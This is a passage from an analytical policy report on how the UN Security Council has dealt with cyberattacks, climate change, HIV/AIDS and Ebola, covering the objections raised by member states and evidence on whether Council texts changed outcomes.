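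South Korea also delivered a joint statement for 63 states and the European Union, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wanted a larger Council role that would complement the Assembly's work. Supporters differed over what that role should be. Germany suggested that the Council investigate cyber conflicts or help settle them, Ecuador wanted it to add cyber provisions to its texts case by case, and Mozambique thought it could help set norms. Switzerland, which also supported regular Council attention, said writing rules was the Assembly's job.

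Egypt and Brazil preferred to keep the subject mainly in the Assembly, though Brazil had conceded at the 2023 Arria-formula meeting that the Council might have to respond to particular incidents with "tangible impacts on peace and security". Russia said in the June debate that governments lacked even a basic understanding of which malicious acts could directly threaten international peace.

Narrowing the subject did not remove these objections. In November 2024 the Council limited a discussion of cyber threats to ransomware attacks on hospitals and other health services, where the danger to civilians is easy to see. China still called the matter "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other forums would suit it better.

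Members have since discussed cyber threats alongside other technologies. Their meetings in 2024 and 2025 included an Arria-formula meeting on commercial spyware, according to the Stimson Center. On 29 October 2026 they held an open debate on shipping lanes that covered cyberattacks, cheap drones and autonomous vessels. At another open debate on 24 November, on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change, Guterres said that AI could amplify risks in cyberspace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A new informal expert group of Council members on technology was due to meet for the first time in November, according to Global Issues. The group could give the subject some continuity between presidencies.

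### Raising a particular attack

A government that has suffered a cyberattack can ask the Council to discuss it. Georgia came close to doing so after an attack in October 2019 on its government offices, courts, media and private companies. On 21 February 2020 it wrote to the Council's President describing the attack and calling for an appropriate international reaction, but it did not formally request a meeting. It then approached some members informally.

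Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States considered an open briefing on the cyberattack on Georgia, but instead raised it on 5 March in a closed discussion under "any other business". Security Council Report attributes the choice to the scale of the incident and to wider reservations about an open meeting. After the discussion, the three governments told journalists that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied it and said that nobody had provided evidence. The Council agreed nothing, but the three governments had used the private discussion to prepare a public accusation, which gave Georgia more than closed consultations usually offer.

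Many other governments have written to the UN about cyberattacks without asking for a meeting. Albania told the Council in September 2022 that it had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on the Albanian government's digital systems, which Iran denied carrying out. Moldova accused Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation during its 2025 elections. Russia has accused other states, mainly the United States, of organising more than 12 million cyberattacks on its election commission's website. In the letters that Security Council Report examined, none of these governments called an incident a "use of force" or an "armed attack", and few letters of this kind invoke Article 39. The governments may have wanted to avoid pressure to retaliate, or expected a request for Council action to fail.

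Lebanon asked for a meeting after communication devices exploded across the country on 17 and 18 September 2024, killing and injuring civilians. It said that cyber operations had made the remote detonation possible. Algeria, then a Council member, pushed for a discussion, and the Council met on 20 September under its existing item on the Middle East. Several members spoke about the physical harm that digital operations could cause. Russia, despite its general objections, suggested that Lebanon use the Assembly's directory of contacts to clarify what had happened.

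Lebanon had several advantages over Georgia. The harm was immediate and visible, the wider conflict was already on the Council's agenda, and the accused state, Israel, was not a Council member. The meeting is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after an attack that only disabled computers.

### Why the Council has not agreed a general text

After the 2021 debate, Estonia consulted members one by one about a draft presidential statement. In the draft, the Council would have expressed concern about malicious uses of digital technology, noted that existing international law applied to states' activities, and recognised the Assembly's progress. It contained no new duties, at least as Security Council Report describes it, and members generally supported its aims. But they disagreed about the wording on international law, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with negotiations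 in the Assembly, so Estonia abandoned the draft.

Council members, including all five permanent members, had accepted elsewhere that international law applies in cyberspace, but they could not repeat this principle in the Council. This may be because the permanent members disagree about when a cyber operation would justify a military response.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States say that a cyber operation can be an "armed attack" if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack, and that the victim then has a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. Commonly cited examples of cyber operations that could amount to a use of force include causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a town or making aircraft crash by disabling air traffic control. Even these three governments differ on details. The United States says that the attacker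 need not be a state, while France says that a state must be directly or indirectly responsible.

China wants any discussion of self-defence to avoid "encouraging or legitimising conflict". Russia says there is no consensus on treating malicious digital activity as an armed attack. It also wants a new binding treaty, and in March 2023 it submitted an outline for one to the Assembly's working group. A short Council sentence saying that existing law applies would therefore have suited Western governments better than Russia, because those governments could have cited it to support their views on self-defence.

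Governments also disagreed outside the Council. Negotiators for the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration that governments adopted in September 2024, deleted a proposed section on the misuse of digital technology. The section would have reaffirmed that international law and the voluntary norms mattered for a peaceful digital environment. So using a forum open to every government did not by itself resolve the disagreement.

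The following month Switzerland secured the Council's agreement to a presidential statement on scientific developments, in which members said that such developments must be consistent with international law. The broader subject probably helped, because the text implied nothing specific about responding to a cyberattack. But an effort to have the Secretary-General report on the subject failed.

Another difficulty is attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Attackers can route their activity through other people's computers or imitate another group's methods. Investigators may trace an operation to a device without learning who ordered it, and the evidence is often spread across several countries. To hold a state responsible, they must also show a clear connection, for example that the state directed, funded or knowingly tolerated the attackers.

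Russia has argued that until governments solve the problem of attribution, Council discussions may become an "exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". The CyberPeace Institute's head drew the opposite conclusion at the 2024 debate: "There cannot be de-escalation without attribution." Russia's argument is reasonable against condemning a government on weak evidence, but less persuasive against a general text, which need not accuse anyone.

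Permanent members also have their own cyber operations to protect. Several European governments have publicly blamed a hacking group linked to the Russian state for spying on political parties and public institutions. In July 2026 NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) described Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" as a threat to allied security. Iran says Israel, with American support, carried out past cyberattacks on its nuclear facilities, including Stuxnet. At the 2024 debate China complained that "a certain country" had made cyberspace a domain of military operations and was building cyber alliances. If a permanent member agrees to general language now, other governments may later quote it in a complaint against that member.

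Private ownership complicates any response because the Council mostly addresses states, while companies run much of the world's digital infrastructure and governments may not control the systems that attackers use or damage. The Council could still adopt a text, since it appealed directly to airlines and shipping companies during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Of the four difficulties, the dispute over law is the best documented reason for the failure of Estonia's draft. Attribution and private ownership probably matter more when members have to decide how to respond to a particular attack.

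### Agreement on terrorism

The Council has had less difficulty dealing with cyber threats when the attackers are terrorists. In resolution 1373, adopted soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it called on states to share information about terrorist groups' use of communication technologies. Later resolutions covered online recruitment, fundraising and digital evidence. In February 2017, during Ukraine's presidency, the Council adopted resolution 2341 on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorist attacks. As of March 2026, this was the only Council resolution containing the word "cybersecurity". In it, the Council called on states to improve their preparations and told its Counter-Terrorism Committee to look for good practices and weaknesses.

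The Council has even imposed a binding duty that covers one kind of digital activity. States must freeze the assets of people and groups on its Islamic State and Al-Qaida sanctions list. In 2015 the Council confirmed that this included resources used for "Internet hosting and related services" to support those listed. The Council could do this without deciding when a cyberattack is an armed attack and without accusing a permanent member.

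Agreement may be getting harder as the technology changes. At a February 2026 meeting on Islamic State, speakers warned about the group's use of cyber tools, cryptocurrency and AI, according to the United Nations. Council members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years on 11 September 2026, after reportedly tense talks over its wording on technology and particular groups, according to Global Issues.

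In country mandates, the Council has dealt mainly with false information online. It has told several missions to monitor or counter campaigns that endanger civilians or UN staff. An independent study for the UN's peacekeeping department suggested that future missions might also protect computer networks, with specialists called "digital blue helmets". Some governments doubted this was feasible, and missions that are losing troops and money are unlikely to take on such work soon.

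### North Korea and the loss of the expert panel

The Council came closest to acting against a state's cyber operations through its sanctions on North Korea. For years a panel of experts reported to the Council's sanctions committee on how North Korea stole money from banks and cryptocurrency companies and spied on governments that were enforcing the sanctions. The panel investigated about 60 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. According to South Korea, the panel's last report found that illicit cyber activity paid for 40 per cent of North Korea's programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The thefts had a much more direct link to international security than most cyberattacks, because they financed weapons that the Council had already prohibited.

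In May 2022 the United States proposed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions on the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation that it said was subordinate to North Korea's main intelligence agency. The Council would also have called on states to take "appropriate measures" to stop North Koreans from using their territory for cyber operations that evaded sanctions or supported the weapons programmes. Such measures could have included sending the people involved home and closing businesses associated with them. After some members raised practical concerns, the United States clarified that these were only examples.

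The cyber provisions had strong support during the negotiations, according to Security Council Report. Thirteen members voted for the resolution on 26 May, but China and Russia vetoed it. The cyber provisions were part of a wider package of new sanctions, so the veto does not show that either government would have rejected them in a separate vote. If the resolution had passed, the Council would have applied one of the General Assembly's voluntary norms to a particular sanctions regime. Under that norm, states should not knowingly let attackers use their territory.

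In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel's mandate. The sanctions and the committee remained, but the Council lost the experts who had investigated violations and published their findings. South Korea and Malta were still relying on the panel's work at the open debate that June, when Cho called the panel "now defunct".

The panel had also partly answered Russia's complaint about unproven accusations. Its experts worked under a Council mandate and examined suspected attacks over several years, so Council members did not have to rely only on one government's claims about another. Members could still disagree with the panel's findings, and it covered only one country. Without it, governments that want to raise North Korean hacking in the Council have to rely more on national intelligence and private companies, whose evidence Russia can more easily dismiss as partisan.

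## Answering objections about sovereignty and the Council's mandate

Opponents raise six objections to new subjects on the Council's agenda. They say that Council action leaves out most governments, as Russia has complained about cyber threats; that another UN body should handle the subject; that calling it a security issue opens the way to sanctions or force; that it is each country's own business; that its link to conflict is unproven; and that rich states are shifting blame onto poor ones.

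### Fifteen governments acting for 193

Any UN member can negotiate, propose amendments and vote in the General Assembly, but a government outside the Council can usually only make a speech to it. Russia said in the 2024 cyber debate that moving the subject to the Council "automatically excludes all States who are not on the organ", according to the United Nations. Egypt said that the Council should not become "a legislative body that attempts to set norms and rules" for everyone else. The veto makes this worse, because any one of five governments can block a rule that would inconvenience it.

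Supporters can reply that under Article 24 of the Charter all UN members agreed to let the Council act on their behalf. Most Council texts on these subjects contain only requests, so the Council decides very little for other governments. Russia is also poorly placed to speak for governments outside the Council, since it vetoed a climate draft that 113 of them had sponsored. But the objection's merit doesn't depend on who raises it, and countries without a veto often raise it too.

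Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, tried to measure what governments dislike about the Council. They took seven General Assembly debates on the Council's annual reports between 1991 and 2009 and coded 1,531 remarks as positive or negative, of which 73 per cent were negative. Of the negative remarks, 65 per cent concerned the Council's procedures, such as secrecy and great-power dominance, and 24 per cent concerned its performance. Only 11 per cent concerned its legal mandate, including 5 per cent about taking over other bodies' powers and 3 per cent about stretching the idea of a threat to the peace.

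These figures describe attitudes to the Council in general, and legal objections may well become more common when someone proposes a particular new subject. On average, only 43 states took part in each debate, and Binder and Heupel acknowledge that governments probably use such occasions more to criticise than to praise. Still, resentment of how the Council works seems much more widespread than the belief that it is breaking the Charter, so a sponsor who answers only the legal arguments will leave most of that resentment unanswered.

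Lack of transparency was the most common complaint, at 20 per cent of negative remarks, but transparency accounted for 39 per cent of the positive ones. Governments evidently notice when the Council becomes more open. A sponsor can't change the membership, but it can show drafts to non-members early and consult those most affected, as the Council did with troop-contributing countries before its 2000 resolution on HIV/AIDS.

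### Another body with the mandate and the expertise

When a new threat reaches the Council, another institution is usually already working on it. The climate convention (UNFCCC), the World Health Organization and the Assembly's cyber bodies all have wider membership than the Council and more specialised knowledge. If the Council produces its own text, a government that did badly in the larger forum can try again in a smaller one. New subjects also leave the Council less time for wars. Colombia told the Assembly in 2006 that issues outside the Council's mandate were diluting its agenda.

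The UN Charter allows some overlap between the subjects that UN bodies handle. Security Council Report points out that under Article 65 the Economic and Social Council can send the Security Council information and must assist it on request. Its president briefed the Security Council in November 2020 at a meeting largely about climate change and COVID-19. South Korea argued in 2024 that the Security Council and the General Assembly already both worked on small arms, terrorism and non-proliferation without interfering with each other. Some tasks also belong to the Security Council alone. For example, climate negotiators can't change a peacekeeping mission's mandate.

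Sometimes no other body is responsible for a threat. Conca, Thwaites and Lee (2017), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, note that refugee law protects people who cross a border for fear of persecution, and that existing treaties do not cover a country whose whole territory becomes uninhabitable. They thought this gap would put pressure on the Council to respond, but that the UNFCCC might have done just enough to keep the Council out by setting up a task force on displacement.

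The existence of another forum is a poor reason to keep a subject out of the Council altogether, but a better reason to oppose a text that would do that forum's work. For example, a Council statement on how international law applies to cyberattacks would overlap with the General Assembly's negotiations, while instructions to a UN mission would not.

### How each side reads resolution 63/281

Both sides of the climate dispute cite resolution 63/281, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 3 June 2009. The Pacific island states had taken the issue to the Assembly after the Security Council's first climate debate. Their draft called on the Council by name to address the threat, according to IISD (2009), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The adopted text, *Climate change and its possible security implications* (UN General Assembly, 2009), does not call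 on the Council by name.

Opponents of a Council role rely on the preamble, where the Assembly gave the Council primary responsibility for peace and security but placed "sustainable development issues, including climate change" with itself and the Economic and Social Council. It also called the UNFCCC "the key instrument". Supporters rely on the first operative paragraph, where the Assembly invited "the relevant organs of the United Nations" to do more about climate change, "including its possible security implications". The Council is the obvious organ for security implications. But in the same paragraph the Assembly limited each organ to acting "as appropriate and within their respective mandates", and governments disagreed about whether the Council's mandate covered climate change.

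The compromise extends to a footnote, which lists the British letter proposing the 2007 debate alongside the protests from the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77. Conca and colleagues think the resolution created political space for the Council, which seems right, but the gain was modest. The Assembly neither forbade the Council to discuss climate change nor asked it to act, and it requested that a report on the security implications be sent to the Assembly itself. Resolution 63/281 is hard to cite as an endorsement of Council action, because the Council's name disappeared from the request, or as a prohibition, because the Assembly mentioned security implications in an invitation to several organs.

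### The split among developing countries

Most of the Pacific island states that sponsored the resolution belong to the Group of 77, whose leaders had protested against the Council's first debate. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Climate Change* quotes President Marcus Stephen of Nauru, who replied in 2011 that he understood the worry about encroachment, but that the islands were more concerned about "the physical encroachment of the rising seas".

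Other island states disagreed. In the same debate, the Caribbean Community supported the Group of 77, which had urged the Council to "refrain from encroaching on the functions and powers" of the Assembly. India opposed a Council role but accepted that small islands faced an "existential threat". Positions also changed over time, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean Community member, voted for the 2021 climate draft.

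This split weakens the claim that the Council was imposing a rich countries' agenda, since some of the poorest and most exposed governments were asking for its help. But it doesn't show that vulnerable states as a group wanted the Council involved. An article published by Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs reports that in UN debates the permanent members refer to climate change as a security issue more than the most threatened countries do. It also notes that the permanent members would gain power if the Council's mandate grew. A sponsor who speaks for vulnerable countries should therefore be able to name the ones that have asked for the Council's help.

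### From a security label to sanctions or force

In 2007 India told the Council that treating "an uncertain long-term prospect" as a security threat "amounts to an informal amendment" of the Charter. If the Council can call a gradual trend a threat to the peace, its enforcement powers could reach almost any national policy. Russia raised a similar fear about cyber operations in 2021, when Nebenzia accused some countries of twisting agreed texts to justify sanctions "and even possible use of force". Conca and colleagues found that many states worry that efforts to prevent conflict could lead to the preventive use of force.

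Sponsors usually answer that their drafts contain nothing of the kind, and so far this has been true. But the chapter *The United Nations Security Council's Legislative and Enforcement Powers and Climate Change* does examine how the Council might use those powers to get around slow climate negotiations.

Each further step needs a new Council decision, with nine votes and no veto. Security Council Report considers it highly unlikely that the Council would punish the biggest emitters, because some of them are permanent members. The Council called the 2014 Ebola outbreak a threat to the peace but took no coercive measures.

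This is more reassuring for some governments than for others. China and Russia can veto any sanctions that might follow from a text, so their alarm is hard to take at face value. India, Egypt and Brazil would have to rely on another country's veto. Governments with no veto and no close ally among the permanent members have the most reason to care what a general text might lead to.

### Legal limits on the Council

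Article 24(2) of the Charter requires the Council to act "in accordance with the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations". These are broad, and a government that thinks the Council has exceeded them has few forums in which to challenge it.

In the leading case, Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The trial judges refused to rule on this, saying that they were not a constitutional court. The appeal judges disagreed in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), holding that they could examine the legality of the tribunal's creation, but only to establish whether they had jurisdiction over the case. One of the five appeal judges objected even to this in a separate opinion.

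In the Tadić case, the appeal judges found that Article 39 gives the Council very wide discretion but does not put it above the law, so a threat finding must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. Tadić's challenge failed because there had plainly been an armed conflict in the former Yugoslavia. A threat finding about a disease or a technology in a country at peace would test those limits harder, but it might never reach a court. The International Court of Justice has said that it has no power of judicial review over UN organs' decisions, though it can comment on them when they matter to a case before it.

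Lawyers have argued most about two resolutions that the Council adopted under Chapter VII. In resolution 1373 (2001), it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' funds. In resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, including through export and border controls. Neither resolution was limited to a particular country or crisis, and neither had an end date.

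Critics say the Council was legislating when it adopted resolution 1540. In their view, the Charter lets the Council respond only to specific situations, while states take on general duties by agreeing to treaties. India wrote to the Council in April 2004 that it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Defenders reply that Article 39 does not exclude general threats, and that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. The United Kingdom denied that the resolution was legislation.

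Musmeci's *Taking Stock* (2023) agrees with the critics about what the Charter originally allowed. But it finds that governments widely welcomed and sponsored later resolutions of this type on foreign terrorist fighters, and argues that this practice now affects how lawyers should interpret Article 41. This argument may not help much with other subjects, because few governments expected to be the target of rules against terrorists, whereas rules on emissions or software would affect many of them directly.

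The two resolutions make the fear of escalation more reasonable, since they show that the Council can respond to a general threat by imposing duties on all states. They also show that it has to do so openly. Governments could see from the text that the duties were binding, and every permanent member voted for them.

### Domestic jurisdiction

Myanmar told the Assembly in 2000 that it was "highly questionable" to involve the Council in domestic matters because of a "perceived potential threat to peace and security". Nebenzia applied the same principle to the internet in 2021, saying each country should decide how to regulate its own information space. Such complaints rest on Article 2(7) of the Charter, which bars UN intervention in domestic affairs. According to Conca and colleagues, some states also resisted the stigma of appearing on the Council's agenda as "fragile" when UN officials began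 giving the Council "horizon scan" briefings on emerging instability.

One reply to the sovereignty objection is that the effects cross borders, as they did when the attack on Ukraine's satellite internet affected German wind turbines. Another is that a discussion, or a request that a government is free to refuse, hardly amounts to intervention. The Council's case is stronger still when it has consent, as it did for its Ebola resolution in 2014.

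Relying on consent doesn't work when the danger is a government's own policy and that government refuses to change it. Article 2(7) makes an exception only for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which are the measures objectors fear. In any one text, a sponsor has to choose between promising to respect sovereignty and seeking the means to override it.

### An unproven link to conflict

Russia said in 2021 that the climate draft would divert attention from the real causes of conflict in particular countries. Security Council Report partly shares the practical worry behind this objection. If nobody can say how much climate change contributed to a war, it is hard to say what the Council should do about it.

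Some people see drought as a cause of Syria's civil war. Conca and colleagues point out that a useful warning would also have had to cover water management, farmers' livelihoods and changes to rural subsidies. An official who knew only about the drought could not have predicted the war.

Article 34 allows the Council to investigate a situation to find out whether it is dangerous, so blocking a request for a report because there is too little evidence is circular. The Council also does not always need to establish what caused a dispute. Crisis Group has argued that how governments manage land and water can raise or lower the risk of violence as the climate changes. UN officials can help herders and farmers agree on migration routes without calculating how much of their dispute is due to warming.

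The more the Council is asked to do, the stronger the evidence should be. Weak evidence may justify a study or some training, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions. After the 2021 vote, Niger asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change. The question was fair because in 2020 the Council had said the pandemic was likely to endanger peace while its effects on conflict were still far from clear.

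### Shifting blame from rich states to poor ones

Rich countries produced much of the pollution behind climate change, but a Council text on climate and conflict is mostly about the poor countries where conflicts happen. According to the United Nations, India told the Council in 2021 that the attempt to discuss climate change there seemed to come from a wish "to evade responsibility in the appropriate forum". India wanted developed countries to provide $1 trillion in climate finance. China said the draft resolution could give those countries new excuses to avoid their commitments.

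The record gives this objection some support. The Council's climate wording has mostly concerned Africa, while African governments got little from the Council on AIDS drugs or vaccine patents. Governments agreed in the UNFCCC that the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation.

But countries can also use a security framing to accuse rich states. In the 2007 debate Tuvalu called climate change "a chemical war of immense proportions", and Namibia compared it to "low-intensity biological or chemical warfare". Both descriptions imply an attacker other than the country speaking. Niger, which co-wrote the 2021 draft, was asking for attention to a danger it faced but had done little to cause. China is also poorly placed to object, as one of the world's largest emitters.

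Conca and colleagues suggested that the permanent members could make matching climate commitments and link them explicitly to preventing conflict. That would answer the objection far better than a sentence about historical responsibility. But the permanent members would have to agree on emissions or money, and the Council is badly placed to arrange such an agreement.

### Whether governments apply their objections consistently

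China hosted an informal Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in May 2021, but three years later it called ransomware too specialised and technical for the Council. These positions are compatible if China's real concern is what the Council decides. An Arria-formula meeting produces no decision, and China has generally tolerated debates that produce no text and references to climate in texts on particular countries. Its argument about expertise is less consistent, because epidemics are also a specialised subject and China voted for both the Ebola finding and the COVID-19 resolutions.

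India's position has a similar gap. In *UN Security Council Open Debate on "Maintenance of International Peace and Security"*, Foreign Secretary Shringla (2021) called the June 2021 cyber debate "timely" and said that threats from cyberspace "can no longer be ignored". Six months later India voted against the climate draft, saying that the Council was not the place to discuss climate action or climate justice. The argument that another forum already exists applies equally to both subjects, and Shringla praised the Assembly's work on cyber rules. India could instead distinguish a debate from a resolution, or a present danger from a distant one.

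The United States has changed sides most often, supporting Council texts on climate change in 2011 and 2021 and resisting them in 2020 and 2025. Its position changed with its president, while the relevant parts of the Charter stayed the same.

Russia has been steadier on cyber operations, but on health it accepted a threat finding about Ebola despite the World Health Organization's leading role.

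Some states have also moved from opposing wider Council action to supporting it. In 2000 Viet Nam warned the Council not to "expand its purview beyond what is authorized under the Charter", but it voted for the climate draft in 2021. Colombia complained about a diluted agenda, then co-sponsored the Ebola resolution eight years later.

A government can use a good argument selectively, so none of this makes an objection wrong, but it does help a sponsor work out what the government actually wants. Someone negotiating with China should probably spend less time defending the Council's expertise and more discussing what the text would commit it to.

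### What drafting can fix

Sponsors have already tried wording that addresses each objection, with mixed results.

| Objection | Wording that can help | Example | What wording can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen states act for all | Requests instead of duties | Ebola, 2014: 134 sponsors | The Council's membership and the veto |
| Another body has the mandate | Name that body and keep to the Council's own missions | HIV/AIDS, 2000 | Opposition to any Council role |
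| The label leads to sanctions or force | Avoid Chapter VII and limit any threat finding to one case | Ebola, 2014: "in Africa" | A later Council's freedom to go further |
| The matter is domestic | Make help depend on the government's request | Iraq, 2021 | A government that refuses |
| The link to conflict is unproven | Describe the problem as one cause among several | Lake Chad, 2017: "among other factors" | Disagreement about how much it matters |
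| Rich states are shifting blame | Acknowledge states' differing responsibilities | Resolution 63/281, 2009 | Unpaid money and uncut emissions |

Careful drafting works best against objections about causation and domestic jurisdiction, where a few words can remove the claim or power that worried objectors. It can also reduce the fear of sanctions or force, though a government without a veto has to trust that later Council members will be equally restrained. Governments that object to encroachment because they fear duplication may accept a text confined to UN missions, but those that want no general text at all will not, as Ireland and Niger found with their modest draft in 2021.

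No draft can make the Council more representative or fulfil rich countries' promises. But sponsors can consult more widely, and their governments can keep their promises in the forums where they made them. If they do neither, India and others will have good reason to repeat both complaints, however modest the next draft is.

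## Measuring whether Council attention changed the response

A Council text is worth negotiating only if governments, armed groups or UN agencies then act differently. The best evidence comes from Ebola and COVID-19. In 2014 the Council joined a political push that brought in billions of dollars, but dozens of states ignored its request to lift travel restrictions. In 2020 some armed groups announced ceasefires during the pandemic, but most were short and declared by only one side, and the Council's resolution did little to extend them.

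### What would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe how a crisis would have gone without the Council, so any estimate of its influence depends on a comparison. The simplest method is to compare conditions before and after a resolution. This tends to overstate the Council's influence, because the Council often acts when a crisis is close to its worst and other institutions are also stepping in, so some improvement is likely even without a resolution.

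Dates can rule out some effects, since a change that began before a Council vote was not caused by the vote, although a government may hurry an announcement because it knows a meeting is coming. Comparing countries covered by a Council request with similar countries outside it would be a better test. But on climate, pandemics and cyber, the Council has usually addressed all states at once, which leaves no comparison group.

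Evaluators also have to separate activity from results. New training booklets show that officials responded to the Council, but they don't show that fewer people fell ill.

### HIV/AIDS: peacekeepers and money

Six months after adopting resolution 1308, the Council met to review what had changed. The clearest result was an agreement that UNAIDS and the UN's peacekeeping department signed just before the meeting, on 19 January 2001. They agreed to cooperate on voluntary and confidential testing, treatment, condoms and education, according to a US State Department news report, *Security Council Discusses Connection Between Peacekeepers, HIV/AIDS* (Aita, 2001).

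Less had changed for the peacekeepers. Richard Holbrooke complained that the UN's booklets for them were five years old and mentioned only once, in very small print on page 10, that people with HIV eventually die. The booklets did not mention resolution 1308, so commanders could not learn from them what the Council wanted. Holbrooke doubted that the UN was spending even $500,000 on protecting peacekeepers from the disease.

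Each country that supplied troops still set its own rules on testing. Some did not test because of the cost or because they considered it culturally unacceptable. Others had infection rates so high that testing might have revealed they could not field a force. None of this breached the resolution, which only encouraged voluntary testing.

The head of UN peacekeeping, Jean-Marie Guéhenno, told the meeting that the UN had no data on how often peacekeepers caught or transmitted HIV. In many cases neither the countries sending troops nor those receiving them could collect this data. Without a starting figure, nobody could later show that training had reduced infections.

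Some people make a much larger claim about money. The scholar Nana Poku, as The Global Observatory reports, credits resolution 1308 with ushering in two major sources of finance. One was the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the other was PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme. The dates fit, since both came after the resolution, but much else was changing at the same time:

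- UNAIDS had published its first comprehensive data on the epidemic in 1998, which gave campaigners better evidence.
- Rich countries were increasing aid in general, from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003, according to *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*.
- At an international conference in Durban in 2000, activists demanded that AIDS drugs be available to everyone, as *Exceptional epidemics* recounts.
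- Manufacturers developed generic versions of the drugs, and *Rethinking the conceptual terrain of AIDS scholarship* finds that efforts to widen access to treatment then dominated the international response.

The General Assembly's special session of 2001 formally called for a global fund, according to a short history in the medical article *Delivering Phage Products to Combat Antibiotic Resistance in Developing Countries*. The Council had expressed only "keen interest" in discussing access to treatment, so the new funding can't be traced directly to its resolution.

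An indirect effect is more believable. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* attributes some of the epidemic's new prominence to the language of security, quoting Al Gore's speeches in 2000 as an example. Council attention probably helped make AIDS a matter for presidents as well as health ministers. But the dates don't distinguish that influence from the effects of activism, cheaper drugs and rising aid budgets. The funding closest to the resolution's subject was far smaller. For fiscal year 2001, Congress gave the US Defense Department an additional $10 million to help other countries with AIDS education, prevention and testing.

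### Ebola: the UN mission and the money

The largest new commitments to the Ebola response in September 2014 came before the Security Council's vote or through the General Assembly. President Obama announced the deployment of 3,000 US military personnel two days before the vote. The next day, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response in identical letters to the Assembly and the Council. The Assembly established the mission the day after the vote, so Ban didn't need the Council's finding of a threat to peace to create it. The United States had been planning the Council meeting for a week, which may have affected when Obama made his announcement but is unlikely to explain the decision to send troops.

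The case for a Council effect is stronger on fundraising. Donors had delivered $155 million by September 2014, according to *The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder, 2017), an evaluation for the International Peace Institute, a research organisation in New York. By January 2015 the total was $5.1 billion, of which donors had disbursed 49 per cent. The money delivered therefore rose from $155 million to about $2.5 billion in four months.

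Lupel and Snyder attribute the surge partly to the launch of the mission and partly to the high-level meetings of the Council and the Assembly. The United Nations (2016) reached a similar view in its own review, which included 175 interviews. Staff of several UN agencies told the reviewers that creating the mission had made it easier to raise funds. But donors had also seen frightening forecasts. American health officials had estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 cases by mid-January, or 1.4 million allowing for unreported ones. On 30 September doctors confirmed that a patient in Texas had the disease. The Council's vote probably added to the pressure on donors, but nobody has shown how much.

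The mission had its headquarters in Accra, Ghana, with offices in the affected countries, and ran until 31 July 2015. Its job was to coordinate UN agencies and supply vehicles, aircraft and equipment. It adopted targets for isolating patients and for burying the dead safely, since contact with bodies spreads the virus.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent of patients isolated | 1 December 2014 | Met in Guinea and Liberia, and in Sierra Leone outside four western districts |
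| 70 per cent of burials safe | 1 December 2014 | About 95 per cent in Liberia and Sierra Leone, 88 per cent in Guinea |
| All patients isolated | 1 January 2015 | Missed |
| All burials safe | 1 January 2015 | Enough burial teams in place |

These are good results, especially as only 28 per cent of patients had been in isolation on 31 October. But Lupel and Snyder warn that it is hard to isolate the mission's contribution, because local health workers, charities and foreign governments, some of whom had been there for months, were expanding their work at the same time. The mission had only 84 international staff in the region by 14 October and took six to eight weeks to reach full capacity. In *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014) reported a decline by October in the county that includes Monrovia, where about half of Liberia's cases had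 occurred.

Comparing the outcome with the forecasts also doesn't show whether Council attention changed the response. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) describes a model that had predicted about 23,000 cases in Liberia by 31 October if nothing more was done and people did not change their behaviour. Liberia reported 6,525. In the same model, admitting patients to treatment units had by itself prevented an estimated 2,244 cases since 23 September. Care in community centres, safer burials and greater public caution could account for much of the remaining gap, as could errors in the forecast.

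Evaluators were more critical of how the mission worked with others. It was slow to consult charities and affected communities, and it created new coordination procedures even though the UN's humanitarian office already had some. According to the United Nations, an expert panel concluded that the mission had spurred political and financial support but was "less successful in coordinating the effort in affected countries".

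### Ebola: travel restrictions

Travel restrictions offer a clearer test, because the Council made a specific request about them and researchers counted how many states disregarded it. The restrictions did harm. The medical article *Ebola* reports that flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to six, and describes delays to medical supplies and foreign health workers.

*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) examines why governments restricted travel when they did. It records when 44 of 194 states imposed barriers between March 2014 and January 2015. Only Gambia and Bahrain acted before WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August. Almost half of the 44 acted within about two weeks of the declaration, although WHO advised against general travel bans. Allowing for the number of cases, 1.29 more states a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times.

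The Council voted to ask governments to lift general restrictions during a lull in new ones, so its request did not end the first wave. A second wave of restrictions began less than a month later, in the week of 12 October, after a nurse in Texas caught the virus from a patient.

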